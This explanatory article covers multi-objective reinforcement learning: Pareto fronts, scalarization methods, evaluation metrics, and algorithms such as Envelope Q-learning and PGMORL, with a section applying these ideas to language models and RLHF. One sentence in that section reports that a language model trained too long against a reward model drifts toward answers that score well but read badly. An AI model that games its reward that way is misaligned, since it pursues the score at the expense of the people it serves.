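# Multi-objective reinforcement learning and Pareto-front methods, from robot control to language models

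## What it means for a policy to be Pareto optimal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number called a reward, and training adjusts its behavior to increase its total reward over time. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives several rewards after each action, one for each objective. A walking robot may receive one reward for speed and another for saving energy, while a language model may receive one for helpful answers and another for harmless ones. These objectives usually conflict, and often nobody has decided beforehand how much each should count. Many researchers therefore look for a range of good compromises that someone can choose from later.

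The usual approach is to add all the objectives into a single reward. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, whose operators want power, water for irrigation and no floods. An engineer assigns a large penalty to floods, a positive reward to power output and a negative one to unmet irrigation demand, then trains the agent and adjusts the numbers until its behavior seems acceptable. This tries only a few of the possible weightings, and it leaves engineers to settle a trade-off that belongs to a government or to the people around the lake. It also hides the reasons for a decision. Suppose a household robot has smashed a vase. An agent trained on a single total can report only that swerving would have lowered its expected value by, say, 3.451. If it kept separate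 totals, it could show that swerving would have spared the vase but raised the chance of running into the family dog by 0.5%, and its owner could judge whether that was a sensible reason.

The shortcut can also reduce performance. Hayes and colleagues cite two studies of a wet clutch, which should engage quickly and smoothly. The original study got acceptable results from one hand-built reward. A follow-up tried several ways of weighing engagement time against torque loss, and some of its policies were better than the originals.

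### States, actions and a vector of rewards

The standard model is the multi-objective Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a probability distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function. It differs from an ordinary Markov decision process only in the reward function, which returns a vector with one entry per objective after every step. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one.

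A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, while a stochastic policy randomizes. The return vector of a policy lists the discounted totals that it earns on average:

V(π) = E[ r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + … ]

Here rₜ is the reward vector at step t, and E is the average over all randomness in the environment and the policy. Learning algorithms only estimate these vectors, and their estimates can be noisy or biased. Hayes and colleagues recommend evaluating every candidate policy separately and thoroughly before choosing one based on these estimates.

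Many current methods represent the policy by a neural network with parameters θ and improve it by following a policy gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the expected return rises fastest. The classic estimator, REINFORCE, runs the policy for some episodes. For each action along the way it computes the change in θ that would make that action more probable, multiplies this change by the reward that followed, and averages the results. With several objectives, an algorithm can repeat the multiplication once per reward on the same episodes, as Kyriakis, Deshmukh and Bogdan do in *Pareto Policy Adaptation* (2022). The outcome is one gradient per objective:

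gₘ = average over episodes of Σₜ Rₘ,ₜ ∇θ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where Rₘ,ₜ is the total of reward m from step t onward. These gradients may well point in different directions, and a policy at which some weighted average of them is zero is Pareto stationary, a necessary condition for Pareto optimality.

### Dominance and the front

With a single reward, any two policies compare: one earns more, or they tie. Return vectors often do not compare, because one policy may earn more on the first objective and less on the second. A policy dominates another if it earns at least as much on every objective and strictly more on at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto optimal, and the return vectors of all Pareto-optimal policies make up the Pareto front. (Some authors use the name for the policies themselves, which rarely causes confusion.)

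Proofs often use a weaker notion, weak Pareto optimality, which requires only that no other policy does better on every objective. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe an example with five actions in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*. One action has rewards of (0.8, 0.7) and another has (0.8, 0.2). The second is worse, but it is still weakly Pareto optimal because no action has a higher reward on the first objective.

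The whole Pareto front is more useful than one good policy when the trade-off between objectives can only be chosen after planning. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, imagine a public transport system that must keep both travel times and pollution low. If the operator pays for pollution with credits whose price changes daily, and it cannot compute a new plan every morning, it does better to prepare a set of policies in advance and pick one once the price is known. A legislature may be unable to put any price on some things, such as a beautiful view that a new train line would spoil. People generally find it easier to choose among actual alternatives than to state weights for hypothetical ones. Even when the weights are known and fixed, standard algorithms may be unable to handle the formula that combines the objectives.

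The same survey has an example that is worth carrying further. A mining company can send its equipment to a site with only one mineral, to a site with only another, or to a site with both but less of each. With numbers added for illustration, these three deterministic policies have the return vectors

A = (10, 0), B = (4, 4), C = (0, 10).

None of them dominates another. As long as the company must commit to one site, all three are Pareto optimal.

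### Linear and Tchebycheff scalarization

Choosing one policy requires turning each return vector into a single number. Linear scalarization does this with a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, where the weights form a preference vector (w₁, w₂) with non-negative entries that sum to one. A then scores 10w₁, C scores 10w₂, and B scores 4 whatever the weights. At least one weight is 0.5 or more, so the better of A and C always scores at least 5, and no linear weighting selects B. On a plot, B lies below the straight line from A to C, in a concave region of the front. If the mixed site had yielded (6, 6), B would lie above that line and score highest for every w₁ between 0.4 and 0.6.

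The policies that are best for at least one linear weighting form the convex coverage set. If several policies tie for every weighting that favors them, the set needs only one of them. In the example, the convex coverage set is {A, C}, which leaves out B, the only other policy on the front. Whether this omission matters depends on the company. If it sells both minerals on the open market, the prices are the weights, so linear scoring is exactly right and B is never the best choice. But an owner with two clients may prefer B so that both receive something. That owner has nonlinear preferences, even if nobody has written them down.

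Tchebycheff scalarization does find B. It scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, which combines the best attainable value on each objective and is (10, 10) here. Lower scores are better. With equal weights, A falls short by 0 on one objective and 10 on the other, so it scores 0.5 × 10 = 5, and C scores 5 by symmetry. B falls short by 6 on both, so it scores 3, and it still has the best score for any w₁ between 0.375 and 0.625. More generally, Qiu and colleagues prove that Tchebycheff scalarization can find every Pareto-optimal policy, deterministic or stochastic, with suitable weights, while linear scalarization can miss deterministic ones. Since only the largest shortfall counts, a weakly optimal policy can tie with a Pareto-optimal one. Roijers and colleagues break such ties by adding a tiny multiple of the summed shortfalls.

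The drawback of this flexibility is that scores no longer add up over time. Roijers and colleagues work out a case with ideal point (3, 3), equal weights, no discounting, and two steps with rewards (0, 3) and (3, 0). The total reward is (3, 3), which has no shortfall and so a penalty of 0. Scored separately, each step falls short by 3 on one objective and gets a penalty of 1.515 (the 0.015 comes from the tie-breaking term), for a total of 3.03. A linear score gives the same answer either way. The difference matters because most standard algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which splits a policy's value into the reward now and the value of everything after, and this split is valid only when scores add up.

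### Tossing a coin between two policies

So far the company has picked a site and stayed with it. Suppose it instead tosses a coin before every expedition and goes to A on heads and to C on tails. Over many expeditions it averages (5, 5), which dominates B. If only averages count, B is no longer Pareto optimal and nobody should choose it. But on each expedition, one client gets ten units and the other gets nothing.

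The literature has a criterion for each of these two views. *Scalarized expected returns* applies the utility function to the average of the returns. *Expected scalarized returns* applies the utility function to the outcome of each episode and then averages the utilities. The two criteria agree for a linear utility but not for the Tchebycheff score, as the following table shows for equal weights, assuming each site yields the same amount on every trip.

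| Policy | Average return | Linear score (higher is better) | Shortfall of the average return (lower is better) | Average shortfall per episode (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | (4, 4) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| C | (0, 10) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Coin toss between A and C | (5, 5) | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |

The coin toss beats B on the utility of the average (2.5 against 3) but loses to B on the average utility (5 against 3).

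Which criterion fits depends on how people will use the policy. A commuter with a relaxed employer can judge a route by its average, because early days make up for late ones, but a commuter who pays a fine for each late arrival can't. Hayes and colleagues give the more serious example of a patient, who goes through a treatment once and would probably object to a random choice of medicine. They also describe a dam controller that has some chance of opening the gates and emptying the reservoir, which the town nearby would find unacceptable however good the other outcomes were. Most multi-objective research has nonetheless used the utility of the average. In 2021 Hayes and colleagues called the other criterion, the average of the utility, "extensively understudied" in reinforcement learning, and noted that the field had not yet even defined a coverage set for it.

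### Why randomizing fills the dents, and why flat stretches remain

By varying the odds of the coin, the company can reach every point on the line between A and C. In general, the return vectors of all stochastic policies form a convex set, which means that if two vectors are attainable, so is every vector on the line between them.

The reason becomes clear from the occupancy measure, which Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) use in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*. The occupancy measure μ of a policy gives the share of its discounted time that the agent spends in each state taking each action. The return vector is a weighted sum of reward vectors, with these shares as the weights:

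V(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a)

A policy affects its return only through its occupancy measure μ, the share of time it spends on each state-action pair. In a model with finitely many states and actions, μ is valid if no share is negative and the time in each state matches how often the agent starts or arrives there. These conditions are linear, so a mixture of two valid measures also meets them. A policy can produce this mixture by choosing actions in each state in proportion to their shares. Since the return is linear in μ, mixing two measures mixes their return vectors in the same proportions. The achievable return vectors form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners.

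A convex set has no dents, so linear weights no longer miss Pareto-optimal policies. Qiu and colleagues prove that, for stochastic policies, the Pareto-optimal policies are exactly those that maximize a linear score with strictly positive weights. It would seem to follow that a weight sweep is enough, in which one trains a policy with weights (0, 1), another with (0.1, 0.9), and so on up to (1, 0), and collects the results.

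This plan fails where the front is flat. With randomization allowed, the company's front is the whole line from A to C, on which the two yields always sum to 10. The weighted sum is highest at A when w₁ is above 0.5 and at C when w₁ is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every point on the line scores 5, and a training run may end on any of them. A sweep over eleven evenly spaced weightings therefore returns A five times, C five times, and one arbitrary point on the line. Under the Tchebycheff score, the best point for a given w₁ is (10w₁, 10 − 10w₁), so evenly spaced weights give evenly spaced compromises. For example, weights of (0.3, 0.7) give (3, 7).

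Kubo and colleagues observe that methods built on linear weights also tend to settle on corners of the front in practice. They use a smoothed Tchebycheff score, which replaces the maximum with a differentiable formula, and prove that every strictly positive preference vector then has exactly one best return vector. This return vector changes gradually with the preferences, as long as no weight comes too close to zero. The proof is for finite models with exact policies. For neural networks of limited size, which can represent only some policies, they give experiments but no theory.

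A sweep over evenly spread weights need not produce evenly spread policies. Hayes and colleagues simulated a dam with two objectives, preventing floods upstream and meeting the demand for water. They did thirty separate training runs, each with linear weights drawn at random, and most landed near a single return vector, about −1.0 for flooding and −10.7 for demand. One run of a related algorithm that explicitly favors spread among its solutions produced a much more even range. This is one toy problem, and the policies were deterministic, so dents in the front as well as flat stretches may have contributed to the clustering.

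### Scoring a set of policies

When an algorithm returns a set of policies, many papers use the hypervolume to measure how good the set is. The experimenter fixes a reference point, normally one worse than every policy of interest, and measures the volume of the region between that point and the return vectors. With two objectives, this is an area. Each policy covers the rectangle between its return vector and the reference point, and overlaps count once.

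With the reference point (−2, −2), A and C each cover a rectangle of area 12 × 2 = 24, and the rectangles overlap in a square of area 2 × 2 = 4, so the set {A, C} has a hypervolume of 24 + 24 − 4 = 44. The set {B} covers 6 × 6 = 36 and ranks lower. With the reference point (−1, −1), {A, C} covers 11 + 11 − 1 = 21 and {B} covers 5 × 5 = 25, so the ranking flips even though the policies are the same. Hypervolumes from different reference points are therefore not comparable, and even with a common reference point, a ranking can depend on where the experimenter put it.

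Hayes and colleagues prefer measures based on users' preferences. One such measure, expected utility, is the average score users get when their preferences are drawn at random and each takes the best policy in the set for those preferences. If the utilities are linear and all weightings are equally likely, the set {A, C} scores 7.5 on average and B alone scores 4. Adding B to {A, C} leaves the average at 7.5, because no linear user would pick B, but raises the hypervolume, measured from (−2, −2), from 44 to 60. For users with Tchebycheff preferences, adding B reduces the average shortfall from 2.5 to 2.25.

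Expected utility therefore also depends on a choice, the assumed population of users, but this is an assumption about the world that people who know the application can dispute. Expected utility and hypervolume can also grow at different rates during training. At one point in the dam experiment, expected utility almost doubled in a single iteration, while hypervolume grew by 30%.

### Is one reward enough?

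Some prominent researchers doubt that rewards need to be vectors. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that maximizing a single reward in a rich environment could produce most or all of the abilities associated with intelligence. They write that one number can already represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regard multi-objective learning as a special case that a solution to the general problem would also cover. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that a single reward is a vector of length one, so methods for vectors cover the scalar case but not the reverse. (Vamplew and Roijers also co-wrote both of the surveys above, so the reply comes from inside the field.) They point to the dents that weighted sums miss, and to lexicographic preferences, such as safety first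 with cost only as a tie-breaker, which in general no single number can represent. An agent that has learned about each objective separately can also adapt almost immediately when priorities change. They concede that a single reward may be enough for some abilities, such as imitation, but expect it to make a generally intelligent system more dangerous. To some extent the two sides are answering different questions. A scalar reward can lead the mining company to B if it rewards the agent for going to the mixed site. Silver and colleagues claim no more than this when they say that a suitably chosen reward can in principle induce any behavior. But somebody has to know beforehand that B is the goal, and the same reward is of no use to an owner who prefers A. A vector adds little when everyone agrees on the goal, as in the board game Go.

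### The same terms for language models

A language model is also a policy. The state is the prompt together with the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the model gives a probability for every possible token. There is no ready-made reward, because no formula measures whether an answer is helpful. Developers therefore gather comparison data by having people, or another model, mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. (Much of the literature calls this preference data, but it is unrelated to preference vectors.) Developers then use these judgments to train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a score. Under the usual training rule, the difference between two scores is treated as a prediction of the judge's choice, with equal scores meaning even odds and a large gap meaning near certainty. Training the language model to earn high scores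 from the reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

A reward model is only an approximation of the judges, and a language model that trains against it for long enough tends to end up with answers that score well and read badly. Developers limit this by charging the model for drifting away from a reference model, usually a copy from before this stage of training. The quantity to maximize becomes

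average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets the price of moving. A large β keeps the model close to where it started, and a small β lets it follow the reward model further.

When several qualities matter, developers can train a reward model for each, which makes the reward a vector again. They may use a weighted sum of the scores, or maximize one score subject to limits on the others. The choice between averages and single episodes also applies to language models, because they normally sample their answers and so are stochastic policies. A model that answers half of all requests helpfully but recklessly, and refuses the other half, can have a respectable average for both helpfulness and harmlessness, even though each person gets either a reckless answer or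 a refusal.

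## One value function for every weighting: Envelope Q-learning

A sweep over weightings trains each policy from scratch, even though runs with similar weights visit many of the same states and learn similar things about them. Envelope Q-learning, introduced by Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, instead trains one network for all weightings, so that experience gathered under one weighting improves the estimates for the others. It extends ordinary Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it will earn if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the agent moves this estimate toward the reward it just received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state.

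With several objectives the estimates become vectors, and which of them is "highest" depends on the weights.

### Keeping every vector that could be best

Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, solved this by keeping every vector that is best for some weighting. Their example is a guinea pig in a maze with four stashes of hay and carrot, worth (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4). If one food gets more than 0.6 of the total weight, the guinea pig should run to the pure stash of that food. Otherwise it does best at (0.6, 0.6). No linear weighting favors (0.7, 0.4), even though no other stash dominates it, as with the mining company's mixed site B.

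The three useful vectors are corners of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the vectors. Convex-hull value iteration stores such a set of corners, H(s, a), for each state and action, and recomputes it until it stops changing:

H(s, a) = average over next states s′ of [ r(s, a) + γ · hull of all H(s′, a′) ]

The algorithm pools the vectors of all actions in the next state, keeps those that are best under at least one weighting, multiplies them by γ and adds the reward. Barrett and Narayanan prove that for any fixed weights this reduces to ordinary value iteration. Once the sets are complete, the agent can switch to new weights without further learning.

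The drawback is that updates can be slow. If each set holds n vectors and there are d rewards, one update can take up to about n^(2⌊d/2⌋) times as long as an ordinary one, where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. For 20 vectors and six rewards, that factor is 64 million. In the worst case, n grows to the number of deterministic policies. Barrett and Narayanan thought five or fewer rewards manageable. Their demonstration, a small grid with two resources and some enemies, had three rewards and six optimal policies.

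### The envelope update

Yang and colleagues replace the stored sets with a neural network that takes a state and a preference vector w as inputs. For each action, it outputs a vector Q(s, a, w), which estimates the agent's return on every objective if it takes action a and then follows the best policy for w. The agent picks the action with the highest weighted sum w · Q(s, a, w). Axel Abels and colleagues had already conditioned a Q-network on weights. Yang and colleagues use that method as their main baseline, which they call "scalarized", and their own method differs from it in the training target.

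The obvious target would be r + γ Q(s′, a′, w), where a′ is the action in the next state that scores best under w. It relies only on what the network currently predicts for w itself. The envelope update also searches the predictions for other preference vectors:

y = r + γ Q(s′, a\*, w\*), where a\* and w\* maximize w · Q(s′, a′, w′) over all a′ and w′

The weights that do the scoring are still w. Only the entry itself may come from elsewhere.

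Suppose w is (0.5, 0.5) and the network's best entry for these weights in the next state is (1, 1), which scores 1. For the weights (0.9, 0.1), it has already learned an entry of (3, 0), which scores 1.5 under equal weights. The envelope update uses (3, 0) because 1.5 exceeds 1. With no immediate reward and γ = 0.9, the target becomes (2.7, 0) instead of (0.9, 0.9). This is valid because the weights don't affect the environment. If some behavior earns (3, 0) from that state, an agent with equal weights can follow it too. Without the envelope, the agent would have to rediscover that behavior under its own weights.

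In a perfectly trained network, the search would not improve the result, because the best entry for w would already be the one stored under w. The envelope helps training reach that point faster. Yang and colleagues prove that exact updates, repeated for every state, action and preference vector, converge to the optimal scores, and that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The proof covers only the scores, not the vectors behind them, so when two vectors tie, as the mining company's A and C do at equal weights, the network could learn either.

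### Reusing old experience, and a loss in two parts

In practice, the agent takes the maximum over a random sample of preference vectors, because it can't search infinitely many. At the start of each episode, it draws a preference vector and acts on it, with some random actions for exploration. It stores every step with its full reward vector. For each update, it draws a batch of stored steps and a separate batch of preference vectors, then trains on every combination of the two. One experiment used 32 of each, which gives 1,024 training examples. A step taken under a preference for speed alone can therefore also help the agent learn to save energy. This relabeling adapts hindsight experience replay, a technique that reuses attempts at one goal as training data for other goals.

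The network then has to match the targets, and Yang and colleagues use two measures of error:

L_A = average of ‖y − Q(s, a, w)‖²

L_B = average of | w · y − w · Q(s, a, w) |

L_A compares whole vectors. It is hard to minimize because the optimal front consists of many separate solutions, which give the loss surface many local minima. L_B compares only weighted scores, so it can miss errors in individual objectives. For equal weights and a target of (3, 0), a prediction of (0, 3) gets both objectives wrong but has an L_B of zero, while its L_A is 18. The full loss is (1 − λ)L_A + λL_B, and λ rises from 0 to 1 during training. The early phase moves the predictions toward return vectors that some policy can achieve, and the later phase focuses on the weighted score.

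### Four test domains

Yang and colleagues tested the method on four problems. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine on a 10 × 11 grid loses a point per move, and larger treasures are farther away. In Fruit Tree Navigation, the agent descends a binary tree to one of 64 fruits with different amounts of six nutrients, and each fruit is the best choice for some weighting. The third problem is a telephone service for finding restaurants in Cambridge, with a simulated caller and separate rewards for success and brevity. The fourth is the first stage of Super Mario Bros., with separate rewards for progress, time, survival, coins and defeated enemies.

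When the true convex coverage set is known, the coverage ratio measures how well the agent recovers it. The ratio combines the share of found solutions that are optimal with the share of optimal solutions that are found, with a perfect score of 1. Adaptation error is the average relative gap between the utility the agent earns for a given preference vector and the best attainable utility. The other two problems are evaluated by average utility over random preferences.

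| Problem | Measure | Scalarized baseline | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | Coverage ratio (higher is better) | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| Deep Sea Treasure | Adaptation error (lower is better) | 0.165 | 0.152 |
| Fruit Tree, 64 fruits | Coverage ratio | 0.914 | 0.987 |
| Fruit Tree, 64 fruits | Adaptation error | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| Restaurant dialogue | Average utility (higher is better) | 2.38 | 2.65 |
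| Super Mario | Average utility | 162.7 | 321.2 |

Deep Sea Treasure has only ten solutions and is too easy to show a difference between the two methods. In the fruit tree task, both methods find nearly all of the fruits when there are 32, but with 128 the coverage ratio falls to 0.80 for the envelope method and 0.68 for the baseline when each samples 32 preference vectors per update.

The tree results also suggest where the gain comes from. With only one sampled preference vector per update, the envelope has no estimates for other preferences to use, yet the coverage ratio on the 64-fruit tree is already 0.92, compared with 0.63 for the baseline. Something else must explain that gap, probably that Yang and colleagues' network learns the full value vector while the baseline predicts only a weighted total. Adaptation error is better evidence for the envelope itself, because the gap widens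 with more sampled vectors. The error is about 3.2% against the baseline's 4.2% with one vector, and about 1.0% against 3.0% with four.

The dialogue result is weaker than it appears in the table. An ordinary policy with a fixed weight of 0.8 on brevity reached an average utility of 2.53 over the same range of callers, and each figure has a reported spread of about 0.22. In Super Mario, the envelope agent's advantage depends heavily on the weights. It scored 233 against 77 when only coins and enemies counted, but 320 against 302 with equal weights on all five objectives.

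### Recovering preferences nobody has stated

After training, a user can supply a preference vector directly. Yang and colleagues also consider a harder case, in which a new task returns a single number as its reward and the agent must infer the weights behind it. The network stays fixed while the agent draws preference vectors from a bell-shaped distribution, acts on each, and uses REINFORCE and random search to move the distribution's center toward those that earned more reward. Because the agent adjusts only a few preference weights, it needs little data.

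In the fruit tree, where each hidden task rewarded one nutrient, the agent needed 15 episodes to put a weight of 0.96 on protein when protein was rewarded and 0.75 on vitamins when vitamins were. In Super Mario, which was harder, the correct objective had the largest weight in three of five variants after 100 episodes, compared with none for the baseline. When the hidden goal was to defeat enemies, the agent put 0.39 on coins and 0.23 on enemies.

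Yang and colleagues point out that some of this error is unavoidable because nearby preferences can lead to the same returns. Every guinea pig with a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 on hay runs to the same stash, so observing their choices cannot distinguish their weights. Barrett and Narayanan's earlier procedure for inferring preferences from an agent's observed choices returns a range of possible weights instead of a single guess.

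### Linear weights, discrete actions and unstable training

Envelope Q-learning searches only for the convex coverage set, so no preference vector would lead it to the mixed site B. The experiments do not show this weakness. Researchers originally designed Deep Sea Treasure to show what linear weights miss, but Yang and colleagues used a version whose front has no concave regions.

The original method also needs a short list of actions, because the network outputs one vector per action and the update compares them all. A robot joint that can apply any torque within a range has no such list. An alternative is to train a policy network directly, with the preference vector as an extra input. Yang and colleagues did this for Super Mario with an actor-critic method, which trains the policy by policy gradient alongside a critic, a network that predicts the return from each state. The advantage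 of an action is the amount by which its return exceeds the critic's prediction, and training makes actions with positive advantages more likely.

*In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Terekhov and Gulcehre, 2024) applies the same conditioning to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method. PPO takes several gradient steps on the same batch of experience and clips the objective so that changing an action's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, brings no further gain. The multi-objective version draws random weights for each stretch of experience, divides each objective's advantage by the typical scale of its reward, and feeds the weighted sum to PPO.

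Terekhov and Gulcehre compared their PPO versions with Envelope Q-learning on Minecart, in which a cart collects two ores and burns fuel. Their best version had a larger hypervolume (132.7 against 104.7) but a lower expected utility (0.27 against 0.34). They attribute the larger hypervolume partly to their stochastic policies, which cover the front more densely. But a user with linear preferences gains nothing from points between the corners, so the Q-learning agent was better for such users. On a simulated robot arm with four targets, the best PPO version scored higher on both measures, though its lead in expected utility (21.7 against 19.8) was within the spread between runs. Some Q-learning runs did well early and then collapsed, so they scored that method at its best point in training.

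### Where to apply the weights

After giving the policy a preference vector, designers still have to choose where in the training pipeline to compute the weighted sum. In *One Policy, Many Styles*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared four options for training simulated humanoid robots to walk with PPO. Reward-level aggregation adds up the weighted rewards first, so a single critic predicts the total. Advantage-level aggregation keeps a separate critic for each objective and adds up the weighted advantages. Loss-level aggregation also keeps separate critics, but it clips each objective's loss separately before adding up the weighted losses. The fourth option, PCGrad, compares the objectives' gradients and, when two conflict, removes from each the part that opposes the other.

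The preference vector covered five aspects of style: energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. Another reward, for following the commanded motion, had a fixed weight. Huang and colleagues trained each variant three times, for 1.2 billion steps per run. They repeated the comparison without PCGrad in a second, independently written framework with a different robot.

They then raised each style weight from 0.05 to 0.95 in 15 steps, scaling the other four down to match. In the table, "own response" is the average slope of an objective against its own weight, and "spillover" is the average size of the other objectives' slopes against that weight.

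| Framework and level | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Own response | Spillover | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions, reward | 0.316 | 0.763 | 0.454 | 0.285 | 0.761 |
| ProtoMotions, advantage | 0.109 | 0.568 | 0.232 | 0.108 | 0.409 |
| ProtoMotions, loss | 0.103 | 0.572 | 0.225 | 0.112 | 0.414 |
| ProtoMotions, PCGrad | 0.104 | 0.558 | 0.233 | 0.114 | 0.393 |
| MimicKit, reward | 0.238 | 0.769 | 0.510 | 0.402 | 0.870 |
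| MimicKit, advantage | 0.298 | 0.776 | 0.485 | 0.350 | 0.865 |
| MimicKit, loss | 0.290 | 0.771 | 0.500 | 0.352 | 0.858 |

In ProtoMotions, adding the rewards early gave about three times the hypervolume and twice the response, but also the most spillover. In MimicKit, the later options had the larger hypervolume, and the other differences were small. The only result that holds in both is that later aggregation gives less spillover. But some spillover may be what the user asked for, because the weights sum to one. Raising the weight on arm swing lowers the weight on smoothness, so the policy may move less smoothly as a result.

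Huang and colleagues suggest that separate critics preserve information about each objective but weaken the response. This is hard to accept as a full explanation because advantages are linear in the rewards, so with perfect critics the reward-level and advantage-level options would produce the same update. The large gap in ProtoMotions must therefore come from imperfect critics or implementation details, and their experiments do not isolate the cause.

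In a smaller test in a driving simulator with nine objectives, advantage-level aggregation had the highest expected utility but also the most spillover. The strongest own response was a slope of only 0.026. The driving policies took the preference vector as an input, but it had little effect on their behavior.

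## Searching for the front with a population of policies: PGMORL

A policy that takes the preference vector as an input can respond weakly or wrongly to it, as the driving policies did. Separate policies avoid this risk. The simplest way to get them is a weight sweep, which trains one policy for each preference vector in a grid. The runs can use any standard algorithm and can go in parallel.

The grid quickly becomes too large as the number of objectives grows. With weights in steps of 0.1, two objectives need 11 runs, three need 66, six need 3,003 and nine need 43,758. A coarser grid needs fewer runs but leaves gaps, and even a fine one may return the same few policies repeatedly, as the mining company's sweep did. Each run also gets the same amount of training, regardless of how much its policy can still improve under its weights.

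*Prediction-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Robot Control* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2020) presents PGMORL, which allocates training more selectively. It keeps a population of partly trained policies and repeatedly selects which to train further and under which weights.

### Forecasting which training will pay off

PGMORL begins with a warm-up. It creates n policies with random parameters, assigns each policy one of n evenly spread preference vectors, and trains them for a fixed number of iterations with a multi-objective version of PPO. PGMORL makes forecasts only after the warm-up, because early training is noisy and hard to predict. Each policy's critic predicts every objective separately, so when the policy later receives new weights, the critic stays valid and only the weighted sum changes.

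After the warm-up, training proceeds in generations. At the start of each one, the algorithm estimates how much every policy in the population would improve under different weights. For objective j with weight wⱼ, the predicted change in return is

Δⱼ(wⱼ) = A · (e^(a(wⱼ − b)) − 1) / (e^(a(wⱼ − b)) + 1) + c

This is an S-shaped curve that, for positive A and a, rises from c − A to c + A. With A = 200, a = 6, b = 0.5 and c = 100 (numbers chosen for illustration), the objective would lose 81 points at a weight of 0, gain 100 at 0.5 and gain 281 at 1. The algorithm fits the four parameters to its records of earlier training, using only policies whose returns were close to those of the policy in question. Xu and colleagues chose a simple curve because there are few such records. With three or more objectives, the curve does not account for how the remaining weight is divided among the others.

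The algorithm estimates a policy's returns after further training by adding the predicted changes to its current returns. It does this for every policy under a list of candidate weights, then looks for the n pairs of policy and weights that would most improve the front. It scores a front by its hypervolume minus a penalty for sparsity, which is the average squared distance between neighboring points. Finding the best n pairs exactly is generally too slow, so the algorithm picks them one at a time. It adds each pick's predicted point to a provisional front so that the n training runs don't all target the same gap.

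The algorithm trains the chosen pairs in parallel, adds the resulting policies to the population and starts the next generation. A separate archive keeps every policy found that no other dominates, and this archive is the final result.

Xu and colleagues then fill in the gaps between the archive's points. They compress each policy's parameters to two dimensions, group the policies into clusters called families, and average the parameters of neighbors within a family. On most tasks, the returns of these blended policies were within 1% of the intended values. For a simulated two-legged walker, the front consisted of four families with different gaits, and blending across families did not work. Xu and colleagues conclude that one continuous family of policies cannot represent a Pareto front well. However, the families may be separate partly because they descend from warm-up policies that each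 started from different random parameters.

### Results on simulated robots

Xu and colleagues built seven tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator widely used in robot learning. Most trade speed against energy use. The exceptions are the ant, which has to run in two directions at once, and the one-legged hopper, which trades speed against jumping height in one version and adds energy use in the other. Every method got the same number of simulation steps. The table gives the average hypervolume over six runs. "Random pairs" is PGMORL with its pairs chosen at random, and MOEA/D is an older evolutionary method, adapted here to reinforcement learning, that periodically shares good solutions between weightings.

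| Task | PGMORL | One run per weight | Random pairs | MOEA/D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (×10⁶) | 5.77 | 5.66 | 5.69 | 5.61 |
| Hopper, two objectives (×10⁷) | 2.02 | 1.96 | 1.88 | 2.03 |
| Swimmer (×10⁴) | 2.57 | 2.33 | 2.38 | 2.42 |
| Ant (×10⁶) | 6.35 | 5.98 | 5.54 | 6.28 |
| Walker2d (×10⁶) | 4.82 | 4.15 | 4.11 | 4.44 |
| Humanoid (×10⁷) | 4.64 | 3.53 | 3.21 | 4.65 |
| Hopper, three objectives (×10¹⁰) | 3.74 | 3.50 | 3.36 | 3.64 |

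PGMORL has a larger hypervolume than one run per weight on every task, by 2% on HalfCheetah and 31% on Humanoid. Its sparsity is better by a factor of 4 to 36. MOEA/D matches PGMORL's hypervolume on two tasks but leaves much larger gaps along the front.

On all seven tasks, the random version's points lie closer together than those from one run per weight, yet its hypervolume is lower on five. Spreading the training over many pairs is therefore enough to make the front denser, but the forecasts are needed to increase its hypervolume.

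Forecasts based on past training can also be wrong. On Walker2d, PGMORL missed the fastest, most energy-intensive end of the front, which MOEA/D reached. To get there, a policy has to train for a long time with little visible progress. The prediction model therefore predicts little further improvement, and the algorithm moves training elsewhere.

### PA2D-MORL: a computed direction instead of a forecast

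Hu and Luo (2024), in *PA2D-MORL*, drop the prediction model. For each policy they want to train, they compute the gradient of every objective and find the weighted average of these gradients with the smallest length. Unless that length is zero, this average is a common ascent direction. The weights come from the policy's own gradients, so nobody has to choose them or predict their effect. The paper's preprint dates from March 2026, but its copyright is from 2024, so it compares the method with older ones.

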